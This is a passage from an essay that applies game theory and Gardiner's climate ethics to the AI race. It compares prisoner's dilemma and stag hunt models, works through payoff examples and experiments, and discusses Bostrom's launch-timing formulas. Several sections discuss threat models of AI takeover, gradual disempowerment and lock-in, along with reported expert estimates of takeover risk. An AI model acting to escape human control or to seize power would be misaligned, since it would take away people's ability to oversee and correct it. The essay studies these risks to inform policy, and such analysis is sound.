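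Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a conclusion between Barnett's and Tan's. They model two firms that can watch each other and slow down at any time. A disaster would wipe out both firms' future profits. If the risk is low, the firms race. If it is high, racing forever is no longer stable. At intermediate risk, racing and restraint are both stable. Both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone. So Barnett is right that a shared danger can restrain developers, but it may not always do so.

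A commenter who appears to be Barnett argued that labs that would rather everyone slowed down should be lobbying for rules to that effect, and knew of none that were. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Amodei called for slower development, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. This counts against the commenter's argument, though not decisively. Voicing support takes less effort than lobbying, and critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of companies already in the lead.

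Even if there is no tragedy of the commons, the current pace may still be too fast. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also denies that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but because it holds that racing is against the racer's own interest. It argues that racing increases the risks, may bring smaller rewards than people suppose, and makes opponents more likely to race. On that view, a catastrophe would result from developers misjudging their own interests, and the first step would be to persuade them of their mistake.

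Barnett's argument also applies only to disasters that developers could not survive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. When someone uses AI to make intimate images of people without their consent, the victims suffer harm that the developer does not. If such harms accumulate into a catastrophe, as Kasirzadeh suggests they might, each developer can leave others to suffer most of the damage, as a polluter can.

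### A known remedy and an unknown one

Geoffrey Hinton made a different objection in May 2023, soon after leaving Google. *AI pioneer says its threat to world may be 'more urgent'* (Coulter, 2023), a Reuters story, reported his view that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change. In Carrier Management's version of the story (2023), Hinton said the advice on climate is easy, because "you just stop burning carbon" and eventually things will be okay, whereas for AI "it's not at all clear what you should do."

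He repeated the contrast in *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), a telephone interview from the night he learned of his Nobel Prize. He said that climate policy lacks only political will, but that he had no "simple recipe" for AI. In his *Banquet speech* that December, he said we have no idea whether we can stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than ourselves.

Gardiner's account is meant to explain why people fail to do what they know they should. But if nobody knows how to make advanced AI safe, ignorance may explain much of the inaction, and a treaty could not require companies to use a method that does not exist.

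A supporter of the comparison can answer that Hinton has matched the wrong things, because the counterpart of "stop burning carbon" is "stop building more powerful AI", which doesn't require solving alignment. Sharpe defends a version of this in which governments agree now on which warning signs would trigger a coordinated pause, rather than halting immediately. Sharpe also has a rough counterpart to renewable energy in Anthony Aguirre's proposal to build systems that are autonomous, general or intelligent, perhaps two of these, but never all three.

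This answer is good but incomplete. Narrower AI would not do everything people hope for from AGI, whereas solar panels supply the same electricity as coal. A country that had halted AI development would still be tempted to resume it, while countries that have replaced their coal power stations have little reason to go back. A halt would also leave existing systems in place. Fudenberg and Koh assume that systems that are ahead of safety research stay dangerous during a pause until the research catches up, much as carbon dioxide already in the air keeps warming the planet after emissions stop. If the research never caught up, the halt would have to be permanent.

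A country that halts AI development alone makes a sacrifice and may also increase the danger, whereas one that cuts its emissions alone rarely does harm. In the discussion of Sharpe's essay, Carl Shulman argued that an American slowdown without a firm international agreement would let China close the gap, and that the tighter race would leave both countries less time for safety work when it mattered most. Another commenter, Larks, replied that China might pause too, might gain a lead large enough to proceed carefully, or might slow down because it had been copying American work. Shulman thought the first two unlikely and the third partly true, but he still expected the gap to narrow.

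In the telephone interview, Hinton said governments could immediately force big companies to spend far more on safety research, so inaction on AI is not purely a matter of ignorance. Knowing the remedy has also not been enough to solve climate change. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, yet the problem was still getting worse more than thirty years later. It acknowledges that harm from AI may be more immediate, more direct and easier to trace to its source, but calls the comparison "sobering" because people might keep deploying systems they know to be unsafe.

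### What restraint would cost later generations

In Gardiner's model, the current generation takes modest benefits and leaves severe burdens to later ones. AI might instead leave later generations cures for diseases, longer lives and much greater wealth. If so, holding AI back would also harm them, and a generation that continues developing it may be taking a risk partly for their sake.

Jones shows how much this could matter with a second version of his model, which calculates the highest one-off risk of extinction worth accepting for the sake of AI. The figures below assume that AI immediately makes consumption unlimited and that people are moderately averse to risk.

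| Weight on the future | AI does not extend lives | AI halves the yearly death rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| Much greater | 3.1% | 91.2% |

Unlimited consumption alone justifies only a small risk of extinction, because extra consumption matters less and less to people who already have plenty. Caring more about the future lowers the acceptable risk further, since more is at stake. But if AI also extends lives, caring more about the future raises the acceptable risk, because all later generations would live longer too. Jones gives a simpler case in which the same number of people are born each year. Doubling their lifespan doubles the total amount of life, so a utilitarian who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction to achieve it.

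Many readers will take that last result as a reason to doubt the theory. Jones notes that his model treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and that many people disagree. He also calls some of his risk figures "completely made up", so the table is better evidence of how the assumptions interact than of how much risk to take.

A more important limitation is that the planner must use AI now or never. Jones acknowledges that waiting until the risk can be reduced may be better. Suppose a pause delays a cure from 2050 to 2060. People born in 2100 will have the cure either way, though the delay may leave them somewhat poorer. Most of the loss falls on those who die in the 2050s, many of whom are alive today. Extinction, by contrast, would deprive everyone who might have lived later of a life. The case for haste therefore favours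 the living more than the objection suggests, and looks rather like the front-loaded activities that Gardiner describes.

The objection holds in full if a pause would become permanent, or if some other disaster might strike before AI could help prevent it. It also shows that Gardiner's test for moral theories does not settle the matter, because the test rules out imposing severe burdens for *modest* benefits, and the benefits of AI may not be modest. Climate change differs less from AI in this respect than it may seem, because growth powered by fossil fuels has also made later generations richer.

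### Winners and losers at home

Free riding may not explain climate policy either. In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020), the political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that the real obstacle is conflict within countries between those who would gain from climate policy and those who would lose. They reason that if free riding were the main problem, governments would act when others did, and do little without a treaty to stop free riders. Their review of states' climate policies supports neither prediction.

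Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that standard models of collective action make neither of the predictions that the 2020 article tested. In Gardiner's PD2, refusal is the best choice *whatever the others do*, so the model gives no reason to expect countries to copy one another. Nor does free riding rule out all action without a treaty, since a country will still make any cuts that pay for themselves. The theory predicts too little action, and a list of policies cannot by itself show whether action falls short. The reply from Aklin and Mildenberger (2023), *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, argues that such evidence is still missing. The 2020 tests do not refute the theory, but a theory that fits almost any pattern of policy needs better evidence than this one has.

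If the distributive account holds for AI, a country's rules would depend mainly on who has influence there. Countries with no frontier developer would regulate strictly, because few of their voters or companies would lose by it. In the United States, developers, chip makers and investors would resist, and restraint would come when workers, parents or other groups who feel threatened organised against them. The California nonprofits' lawsuit against the developers fits this pattern. If the account is right, supporters of restraint should spend less effort on treaties and more on building coalitions at home.

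But even if Aklin and Mildenberger are right about climate, AI may fit the free-riding model better. Governments fear that a rival will dominate them if they hold back on AI, a fear they do not usually have about cutting emissions. The intergenerational problem Gardiner describes also largely remains when the conflict is domestic, since people who do not yet exist cannot join a coalition.

### Where the two sides part

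The disagreement is narrower than the objections make it look. Barnett's side accepts that competition speeds up development to some extent, and Hinton complains that companies put profit ahead of safety. The points still in dispute are these:

- How much a lead is worth to a developer, compared with the danger that its own racing adds.
- Whether restraint by one company or country reduces the total risk, or only lets a rival catch up.
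- Whether a halt would give researchers time to make AI safe, or would have to last indefinitely.
- Whether restraint postpones the benefits of AI or forfeits them, and how far longer lives can compensate for a risk that later people never exist.
- Whether governments hold back because of foreign rivals or because of companies at home. Both explanations fit a government that refuses to regulate and blames China, since companies that dislike regulation have every reason to encourage that excuse. The two would come apart if China verifiably slowed down: resistance in Washington should then fade if rivalry was the real cause, and continue on some other pretext if it was not.

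## Which game developers and governments are playing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that hopes for an international treaty on AI safety were fanciful. He asked how the climate treaties had gone, and added that climate seems "a dramatically easier problem compared to this". A 2026 forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, quotes and disputes the passage.

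It is disputed whether a developer would still want to race if it were certain its rival would hold back. If it would, the race is a prisoner's dilemma and an agreement needs penalties. If not, the race is more like a stag hunt, and an agreement mainly needs a way for each side to check on the other.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Two developers each decide whether to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gains 4. If one races alone, it expects to gain 10 while the other gains nothing, and it creates a 20 per cent risk of disaster. If both race, each expects to gain 5 and the risk is 30 per cent. A disaster costs each of them *L*, whoever caused it. After subtracting the expected cost of disaster, a developer's payoffs are:

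| | The other holds back | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | −0.2*L* |
| Race | 10 − 0.2*L* | 5 − 0.3*L* |

Three comparisons determine the game:

- If the other holds back, racing pays when 10 − 0.2*L* is more than 4, which means *L* is below 30.
- If the other races, racing pays when 5 − 0.3*L* is more than −0.2*L*, which means *L* is below 50.
- Both prefer joint restraint to a joint race when 4 is more than 5 − 0.3*L*, which means *L* is above about 3.3.

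The developers are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma when *L* is between 3.3 and 30, and in a stag hunt when it is between 30 and 50. At *L* = 40, for example, a developer expects 4 if both hold back but only 2 if it races alone, so it would rather hold back if its rival does. If the rival races, it loses 8 by holding back and 7 by racing, so it would rather race too. Above 50, the game is what theorists call harmony, in which holding back is best whatever the other does. Below 3.3, it is what they call deadlock, and there is no dilemma either, because both would rather race together than hold back together.

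Nobody knows *L* or the risks, so the dispute about which game this is depends partly on what people believe about them. Suppose both developers put *L* at 40, but one is an optimist who thinks the risks are half as large, 10 and 15 per cent. The optimist expects 6 from racing alone and is in a prisoner's dilemma, while its more cautious rival is in a stag hunt. The optimist will race whatever its rival does. If the cautious developer realises this, it will race too, because it expects to lose 7 by racing and 8 by holding back.

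Even when both developers see the game as a stag hunt, each needs some trust in the other, and how much depends on *L*. At *L* = 32, a developer should hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 82 per cent likely to do so. At *L* = 40, 33 per cent is enough.

### The stag hunt in climate policy

Rory Smead and Ronald Sandler used the stag hunt to criticize Gardiner's argument in a commentary on his 2011 book. They thought he had looked for a single game to represent all of climate change, when several games could each describe part of it. In their view, the prisoner's dilemma shows why countries struggle to maintain cooperation once they achieve it, while the stag hunt shows why they may never achieve it. In a stag hunt, countries can be stuck in a poor but stable outcome even though a better one would also be stable.

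Gardiner replied that his account already combines several problems, and that he had considered the stag hunt rather than dismissed it. He accepts that different games can fit different aspects of climate change, but holds that only one can fit any given aspect. There are at least 144 distinct games for two players with two choices each, so anyone who proposes one has to show that it fits.

He then asked why we should think that countries' weak climate policies are the "hare", the second-best outcome they are stuck with. If governments care mainly about people alive today, a weak treaty may be the "stag", the outcome they most want, in which case more trust between them would not produce a stronger one. If governments cared properly about later generations, they might find the danger so serious that they would act whatever others did, which would make the situation a harmony game rather than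 a stag hunt.

Both replies also apply to AI. A government that wants a few more years of growth may see light voluntary rules as the best result available, and proof that its rivals were holding back would then change little. A government that took extinction seriously enough might hold back without any proof. Smead and Sandler's stag hunt describes governments between these two, which would hold back if they were assured that their rivals would too. Anyone who applies it to AI has to show that governments have these preferences.

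Their use of more than one game is also useful for AI, because developers face more than one decision. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a test of how AI models behave in strategic situations, treats races to build more capable systems as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Its designers chose those labels, so the results are not evidence that the labels fit. But two companies could plausibly be willing to adopt the same safety test if each knew the other would, and still refuse to give up a lead.

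### What a state gains by racing alone

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. Superintelligence here means AI far beyond human ability in nearly every cognitive task. They borrow their premises from people who favour racing: the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and states are well informed and care above all about survival.

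From these premises they derive three dangers. A state about to gain such an advantage gives its rivals a reason to attack its data centres before it succeeds. A system that could defeat a superpower's army would also threaten its makers if they lost control of it. The few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy. A state that expects its rival to refrain therefore has strong reason to refrain as well.

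The argument depends heavily on the premise about survival. If a state wants only to survive, it gains nothing by dominating a rival who poses no threat. In the worked example, the lone racer's 10 would then fall to 4 or less, and nobody would be tempted to race against a restrained rival at any positive value of *L*. But some people want more than survival. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei's hope that democracies will "use AI to achieve robust military superiority", and someone who values superiority for its own sake may still be tempted to race.

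Their choice of payoffs also means that cooperation requires little trust. Mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each state and mutual defection 1. A state that defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator gets 0. (These values assume that the second number in each cell of their table is the row player's. If the first number were, as is usual, cooperating would be best whatever the other state did.) With these payoffs, a state should cooperate if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do so, which fits their conclusion that verification could be far from perfect. If the gap between 10 and 2 were smaller, a state would need to be more confident that its rival would cooperate.

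*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* drops the premise about survival and asks how large the danger must be to outweigh the prize. Let *q* be the chance that a new superintelligence causes a disaster, *W* the value of winning and *D* the size of the loss in a disaster. Against a rival who has paused, building pays only if

(1 − *q*) × *W* > *q* × *D*

This holds when *q* is below *W* / (*W* + *D*). If a disaster would be as bad as winning would be good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once *q* passes 50 per cent. If a disaster would be nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 per cent, and if it would be 99 times as bad, 1 per cent. The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, a defender of racing who had claimed that restraint makes no strategic sense unless the chance of doom is well over half. Ash's figure is right only for someone who thinks a disaster would be about as bad as winning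 would be good.

The people who decide may well think something like that. A commenter on the post pointed out that superintelligence could let an individual leader live for a very long time instead of dying of old age, which makes *W* enormous. The post's author replied that most government decision-makers do not take life extension into account, though the heads of AI companies might well do so.

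The payoff from losing the race does not appear in the formula, so the post concludes that fear of losing can never turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but fear can make the stag hunt much harder to solve. Suppose that in the worked example a developer left behind loses 10 instead of gaining nothing. The game still stops being a prisoner's dilemma at *L* = 30. But at *L* = 40, a developer needs to be 85 per cent confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same, up from 33 per cent. Aschenbrenner could accept the post's mathematics and still doubt that Washington and Beijing will ever trust each other that much.

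### How much danger the second racer adds

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the RAND Corporation, take no side on which game it is. Two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates still has a chance *x*, less than one half, of getting there first. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

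(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival is cautious. It equals the increase in the country's chance of being first, multiplied by how much being first is worth. If *A* exceeds *B* by 100 and *x* is 0.3, that gain is 20, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma when the shared loss is below 20. When the loss is above 20, mutual caution and a race are both equilibria, and both countries prefer caution.

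In this model a country always accelerates if it expects its rival to, however terrible the shared cost. This follows from the assumption that one country's haste creates the whole danger, which Abraham and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. A country that joins an existing race therefore improves its chance of winning without adding to the risk. Similarly, in *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, only the winner's system can cause a disaster. In the comments, its author agreed that if the loser's system could cause one too, restraint might be best whatever the rival did. The worked example allows for this by raising the risk from 20 to 30 per cent when the second developer joins, which is why it reaches harmony at *L* = 50.

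Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, reach harmony by another route. They suppose that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins has none. Pausing therefore makes the world safer even when the rival races, because it leaves some chance that the careful state will get there first. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give these results:

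| How bad a catastrophe is, compared with the value of a safe win | Result |
|---|---|
| Less than about 1.6 times | Both race |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 times | Each pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| More than about 8.9 times | Each pauses whatever the other does |

If one state is ahead, it may also pause while the other races to overtake it. A joint pause is easier when the rewards for winning are smaller.

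The paper calls the safe option a moratorium, but models it as slower development that can still produce superintelligence, which is then perfectly safe. If Hinton is right that nobody knows how to make such systems safe, the model makes pausing look much more attractive than it is. Roussel and colleagues also argue that restraint is becoming more rational because people increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger. They cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes, which are better evidence of public worry than of how governments weigh catastrophe against supremacy. Two of the paper's authors belong to the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

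### Whether the game changes over time

The short essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) ranks each outcome from 1 (worst) to 4 (best) for two players and for humanity, a third player that has no move. It does this to show where the two players' interests differ from everyone else's.

According to the essay, climate change starts as a prisoner's dilemma and turns into a stag hunt. Damage accumulates, the reward for polluting shrinks, and governments meet often enough to punish one another. Eventually each player ranks joint restraint first, as humanity does. The essay argues that this shift never happens with AGI, because a lead in AI does not fade, the first to build AGI may win permanently, and the dangers are mostly hidden inside laboratories. Humanity still ranks joint restraint first, but each player ranks it second to racing alone.

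The essay is too hopeful about climate, because accumulated damage changes a government's incentives only if that government cares about the people who suffer it, many of whom will live in the future. The essay also supplies the best objection to its own account of AI. Racing while others hold back is a player's best outcome only if that player keeps control of what it builds. If racing makes loss of control likely, winning is worth little and the game becomes more like a stag hunt. The dilemma therefore lasts only as long as the players believe they can race and win. Researchers could change the game without a treaty by showing convincingly that powerful systems escape control.

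The essay treats AGI as close to a single-round game, but developers make many decisions before AGI arrives and can respond to each other's choices. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other accelerates. The threat works best when careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is probably not imminent. If AGI may arrive in the next round, there is little time left to punish a country that accelerates. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that cooperation may become possible when a model of the race includes existential risks that build up over time.

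Fudenberg and Koh model a more realistic form of restraint than a single promise to stop. The leading firm advances until it is a certain distance ahead of safety research, then waits for the research or its rival to catch up. This is easier to sustain when firms care more about future profits and when their safety research moves faster. Yet even very fast safety research does not guarantee restraint, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that can hide new capabilities for a while can build a longer lead before its rival responds, and so gains more by cheating.

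### Dasdan's Tragedy Index

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper written with help from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, Dasdan (2025) tries to measure how much harder AI is to govern than climate change. Dasdan scores each problem on five conditions, counting low as 10, medium as 100, high as 1,000 and extreme as 10,000. The Tragedy Index is the geometric mean of the five scores (the fifth root of their product).

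| Condition | Climate change | Transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Number and variety of actors | High | High |
| Harm each actor's choice does to others | High | High |
| Pressure to defect whatever others do | Medium | Extreme |
| Collective loss if everyone defects | Extreme | Extreme |
| Difficulty of enforcement | High | Extreme |
| Tragedy Index | 1,000 | 3,981 |

Dasdan writes in the abstract that AI is harder by "orders of magnitude", but 3,981 is only about four times 1,000. Even that factor depends on the scale, which Dasdan admits is somewhat arbitrary. If each level were worth twice the one below instead of ten times, AI would be rated only about one and a half times as hard.

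Dasdan chose the scores, and some reasonable changes to them would change the ranking. Nuclear rivalry gets a low score for the number of actors because few states take part. Few companies build frontier AI, and giving AI the same low score would cut its index to 1,585. Dasdan rates the difficulty of enforcement for AI as extreme because developers can conceal training and copy software. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would need data centres too large to hide. If they are right and the difficulty is high rather than extreme, AI's index falls to 1,000, level with climate change. Dasdan's footnote also puts today's competition between AI companies at about 1,000, although the scores given there produce 1,585.

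The index also assumes which game is being played. Dasdan's third condition requires that each player do better by defecting, whatever the others do, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If that condition fails, its score is zero, which makes the whole index zero. In the worked example, AI could score in the thousands at *L* = 29 and zero at *L* = 31.

### Experiments with shared thresholds

Researchers have also watched people play games in which a group must act together to avoid a disaster. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues put people in groups of six and gave each person €40. In each of ten rounds, every player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

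When the risk of losing the money they keep is 90 per cent, the players are in something much like a stag hunt. If all six give €20, each keeps €20. If nobody gives anything, each has a one in ten chance of keeping €40, worth €4 on average. A player does best to give €20 if they expect the others to do the same, but nothing if they expect the others to give nothing, because one person's €40 cannot reach the target. At a 50 per cent risk, giving nothing is worth €20 on average, the same as each player keeps when the group reaches the target. At 10 per cent, it is worth €36.

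Most groups missed the target. Even when the risk was 90 per cent, only about half reached it, according to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, which repeats that version of the experiment. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* reports that people gave more when the risk was higher, but that most groups still fell just short. Falling just short is the worst way to fail, because the players have already paid most of the cost.

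Those players knew exactly where the threshold was. In later experiments, including one that Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published in 2012, players did not. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* summarises the results. Groups that know the threshold can usually coordinate to stay on the safe side of it. When the threshold is uncertain, coordination collapses and disaster is almost guaranteed, though people still cooperate more than they do when there is no threshold at all. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reports mixed findings on whether it helps to know the odds of the possible thresholds.

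This is discouraging for AI, because nobody knows how capable a system must be before humans lose control of it. The AI race may also be harder than the game. If one of Milinski's players gives nothing, the other five can still save the group by giving €24 each. But restraint by four AI developers can't make up for a fifth that builds an uncontrollable system. A free rider in the experiment only keeps more of their own money, whereas a developer that races alone may take its rivals' customers.

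Many of the players in such experiments are students, which limits what the results can show about companies and states. The results are good evidence that people can understand a shared danger, stand to gain by avoiding it, and still fail to avoid it. They also show how changing the rules, such as by hiding the threshold, affects cooperation. But they cannot show how often governments would fail, because a student risks €40 for an hour or so and answers to nobody, while a government has intelligence agencies, voters, lobbyists and years to negotiate.

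Some researchers have tried to narrow that gap. *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* describes a study of 630 undergraduates at five German universities, some of whom played through representatives they had chosen, as citizens do in international talks. Players favoured representatives who used extortion to make others cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* tested groups of 3, 7 and 11 people and found that even very simple communication helped. Developers and governments can communicate far more than those players could, but they also have more reason to lie.

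Two recent studies use a game designed to resemble the AI race. In each round, a company can develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half steps while adding to the risk of a setback. With the payoffs in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a single round is a deadlock, since two unsafe companies earn 2 each and two safe ones only 1. Over the whole race, two companies that are always safe expect 59 points each, while two that are always unsafe expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback. Both would therefore do better by being safe once the risk of a setback passes about 13 per cent, although unsafe development remains tempting in every round. Players who had fallen behind were the most likely to develop unsafely, which resembles the laggard's decision to race in Roussel and colleagues'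 model.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), AI language models played the same kind of race and followed more extreme policies than people did, so they are poor substitutes for human players. In both studies, a setback harms only the company that wins or the companies that tie for the lead. The results therefore apply more to accidents that could ruin one developer than to a disaster that would kill its rivals too.

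## Who gains, who bears the risk, and when

In game-theoretic models of rivalry between developers or governments, all the players are alive at the same time. Gardiner thinks such models miss the main difficulty with climate change, a conflict between generations that he considers more serious than the one between states. If the same is true of AI, a treaty that satisfied every living person could still leave later generations at risk.

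Gardiner's Pure Intergenerational Problem has two conditions. Almost every generation would prefer that all generations show restraint (PIP1), yet each generation does better by showing none itself (PIP2). Whether AI meets these conditions depends largely on when the harm arrives.

### A takeover within years

In November 2026 Paul Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto. He heads the Alignment Research Center, helped invent the standard method of training AI models on human feedback, and had joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit two months earlier. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he began by warning of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He meant that AI systems would be running the world, and that a person would have as little hope of stopping them as of stopping the American military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Constantin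 (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he put the risk of a takeover in the coming year at about 10 per cent. Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, reports that he also told the audience an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room.

This is one expert's judgement, but the danger could be much smaller and still matter to people alive today. Jones assumes in his model that 1 per cent of people die each year from ordinary causes. A 10 per cent chance, in a single year, of a takeover that killed one person in ten would double the average person's risk of dying that year.

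Gardiner's model fails if a takeover comes this soon. In the earlier example, a generation that overpolluted gained 1 unit and lost nothing itself. Suppose that a generation that rushes AI also gains 1 unit, but adds 5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 100 units. On average it ends up 4 units worse off than if it had held back, whatever other generations do, so PIP2 is false. The first generation then has a reason to join an agreement, which it doesn't have in Gardiner's model. If the catastrophe is extinction, no later generation will face the same choice.

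If people fail to prevent a takeover of this kind, something else must explain the failure, perhaps rivalry among the living or a mistake about the odds. But this result depends on the numbers, because the living would still rush if doing so added less than 1 percentage point to the risk, or if they stood to gain far more than 1 unit.

### A slow loss of control

People might instead lose control gradually, over several generations. Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that states and economies serve people partly because they depend on people's contributions, such as work and taxes, and that this dependence will weaken as AI does more of the work.

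Suppose a country hands its administration to AI systems over a century. Each generation gets cheaper and faster services, but leaves its successors with fewer people who understand how the country runs and with less power to change it. If the systems eventually stop serving people, almost every generation will have reason to wish that all generations had kept the important decisions in human hands, as PIP1 requires. Yet each generation gained by handing over a few more decisions, as PIP2 requires. This case is very close to Gardiner's model, and it can arise without anyone intending harm.

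The model fits less well if the process takes 15 years instead of a century, because most of the people who enjoyed the convenience would live to suffer the harm, and so would have a selfish reason to stop. Early steps may also be easy to reverse, since a government can rehire clerks more readily than it can take carbon dioxide out of the air. The model applies best if the change continues beyond the lifetimes of the people who start it and is hard to undo by the time anyone suffers.

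### Lasting lock-in

AI might also let one generation make its institutions permanent. A government whose police and soldiers were AI systems would not need its citizens' cooperation and could outlast everyone who set it up. If it governed badly, every later generation would wish its founders had shown restraint.

PIP1 therefore holds, but PIP2 fits only in part. In Gardiner's model, each generation can choose whether to pollute, and so faces the same temptation as the one before. After a lock-in, only the founders have had a choice. This makes the problem simpler than Gardiner's, and arguably worse, because no later generation can decide to behave better.

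A dictatorship would also harm most of the people alive when it began, so they would have their own reasons to resist it. A popular lock-in, in which a contented majority used AI to make its values permanent, would be a purer case of exploiting later generations. The majority would gain some reassurance that its way of life would last, while everyone born later would lose the power to change it.

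This possibility is awkward for Gardiner's own remedy. Gardiner proposes a global convention that would recommend permanent institutions with standing authority, in which people expected to live centuries or even millennia from now would have representatives. But any institution strong enough to stop one generation from binding all the others would also have to bind those generations to its own rules.

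### What the living could win

The people who risk a takeover might also gain enormously from AI, which brings back the conflict between generations. Suppose a woman has 40 years left to live, but would have 400 if AI goes well and would die at once if it goes badly. If she counts only her own years and ignores everyone who might live after her, she gains on average from any gamble with less than a 90 per cent risk of death, because a 10 per cent chance of 400 years is worth 40.

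The philosopher Nick Bostrom has worked out this argument in detail. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal disease, since everyone now alive will otherwise die of something. He assumes that people today have 40 years left on average. If all goes well, superintelligence would keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of some 1,400 years. Launching it immediately then improves the prospects of the living if the risk that it kills everyone is below

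1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If quality of life stays the same, the limit is 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent limit drops to 44 per cent if people discount future years at 3 per cent a year, as they do in several of Bostrom's later models. The calculation is also based only on the average. By that standard, a treatment certain to kill 97 people in every 100 would be acceptable if the other three lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom does not recommend accepting such a risk, and he says that his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

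His more useful models allow for waiting. Each year of delay lets safety research reduce the risk, but some of the living die before they can benefit. If research reduces the risk at a continuous rate *r*, Bostrom's formula implies that the living do best to wait until the risk has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *r*)

Suppose the risk is 50 per cent today and research removes a tenth of what remains each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The table applies the formula to people with different amounts of life left. The last row uses the same reasoning to maximise humanity's chance of survival. It assumes, for illustration, that other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent risk of extinction each year and that a successful superintelligence would remove that risk.

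| Whose prospects count | Best wait | Risk of extinction at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Someone with 10 years left | 4 months | 48% |
| Someone with 40 years left | 9 years | 19% |
| Someone with 60 years left | 13 years | 13% |
| Humanity as a whole | 38 years | 0.9% |

In Bostrom's model, an average living person would launch after 9 years, while someone who cared only about humanity's survival would wait another 28. The earlier launch gives many people now alive a chance of a very long life, but it adds about 18 percentage points of extinction risk. The living share that risk, but what they might gain makes up for it. People born later would have had the benefits anyway if a later launch had gone well. Whether people who never exist can have a complaint is a hard question in ethics, and Bostrom deliberately leaves their interests for later work. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*,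 an earlier model of the same choice, Binder (2021) also found that selfish people who value their own survival should accept more risk than would be best for humanity.

Bostrom's model overstates the harm of waiting because it uses too high a death rate. He notes that 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75 per cent of the world's population. His formula uses an annual rate of 2.5 per cent because it spreads deaths evenly over time, although most people die old. At 0.75 per cent, people alive today would do best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent. That figure would rise as today's population aged, and it is still several times higher than humanity's survival would require.

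The table also shows that living people's interests conflict, since the old have much less to lose than the young. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor should generally favour an earlier launch too, and that giving priority to the worst off would shorten the wait. But he also warns that if the people in charge are always young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may postpone the launch again, and nobody would ever receive the benefits.

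Many people consider more than their own lifespan when they judge how fast AI should be developed. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, was 58 when he replied to Bostrom, so he had more to gain from faster development than most. In *Full speed ahead*, he nevertheless calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances.

### What the living should spend

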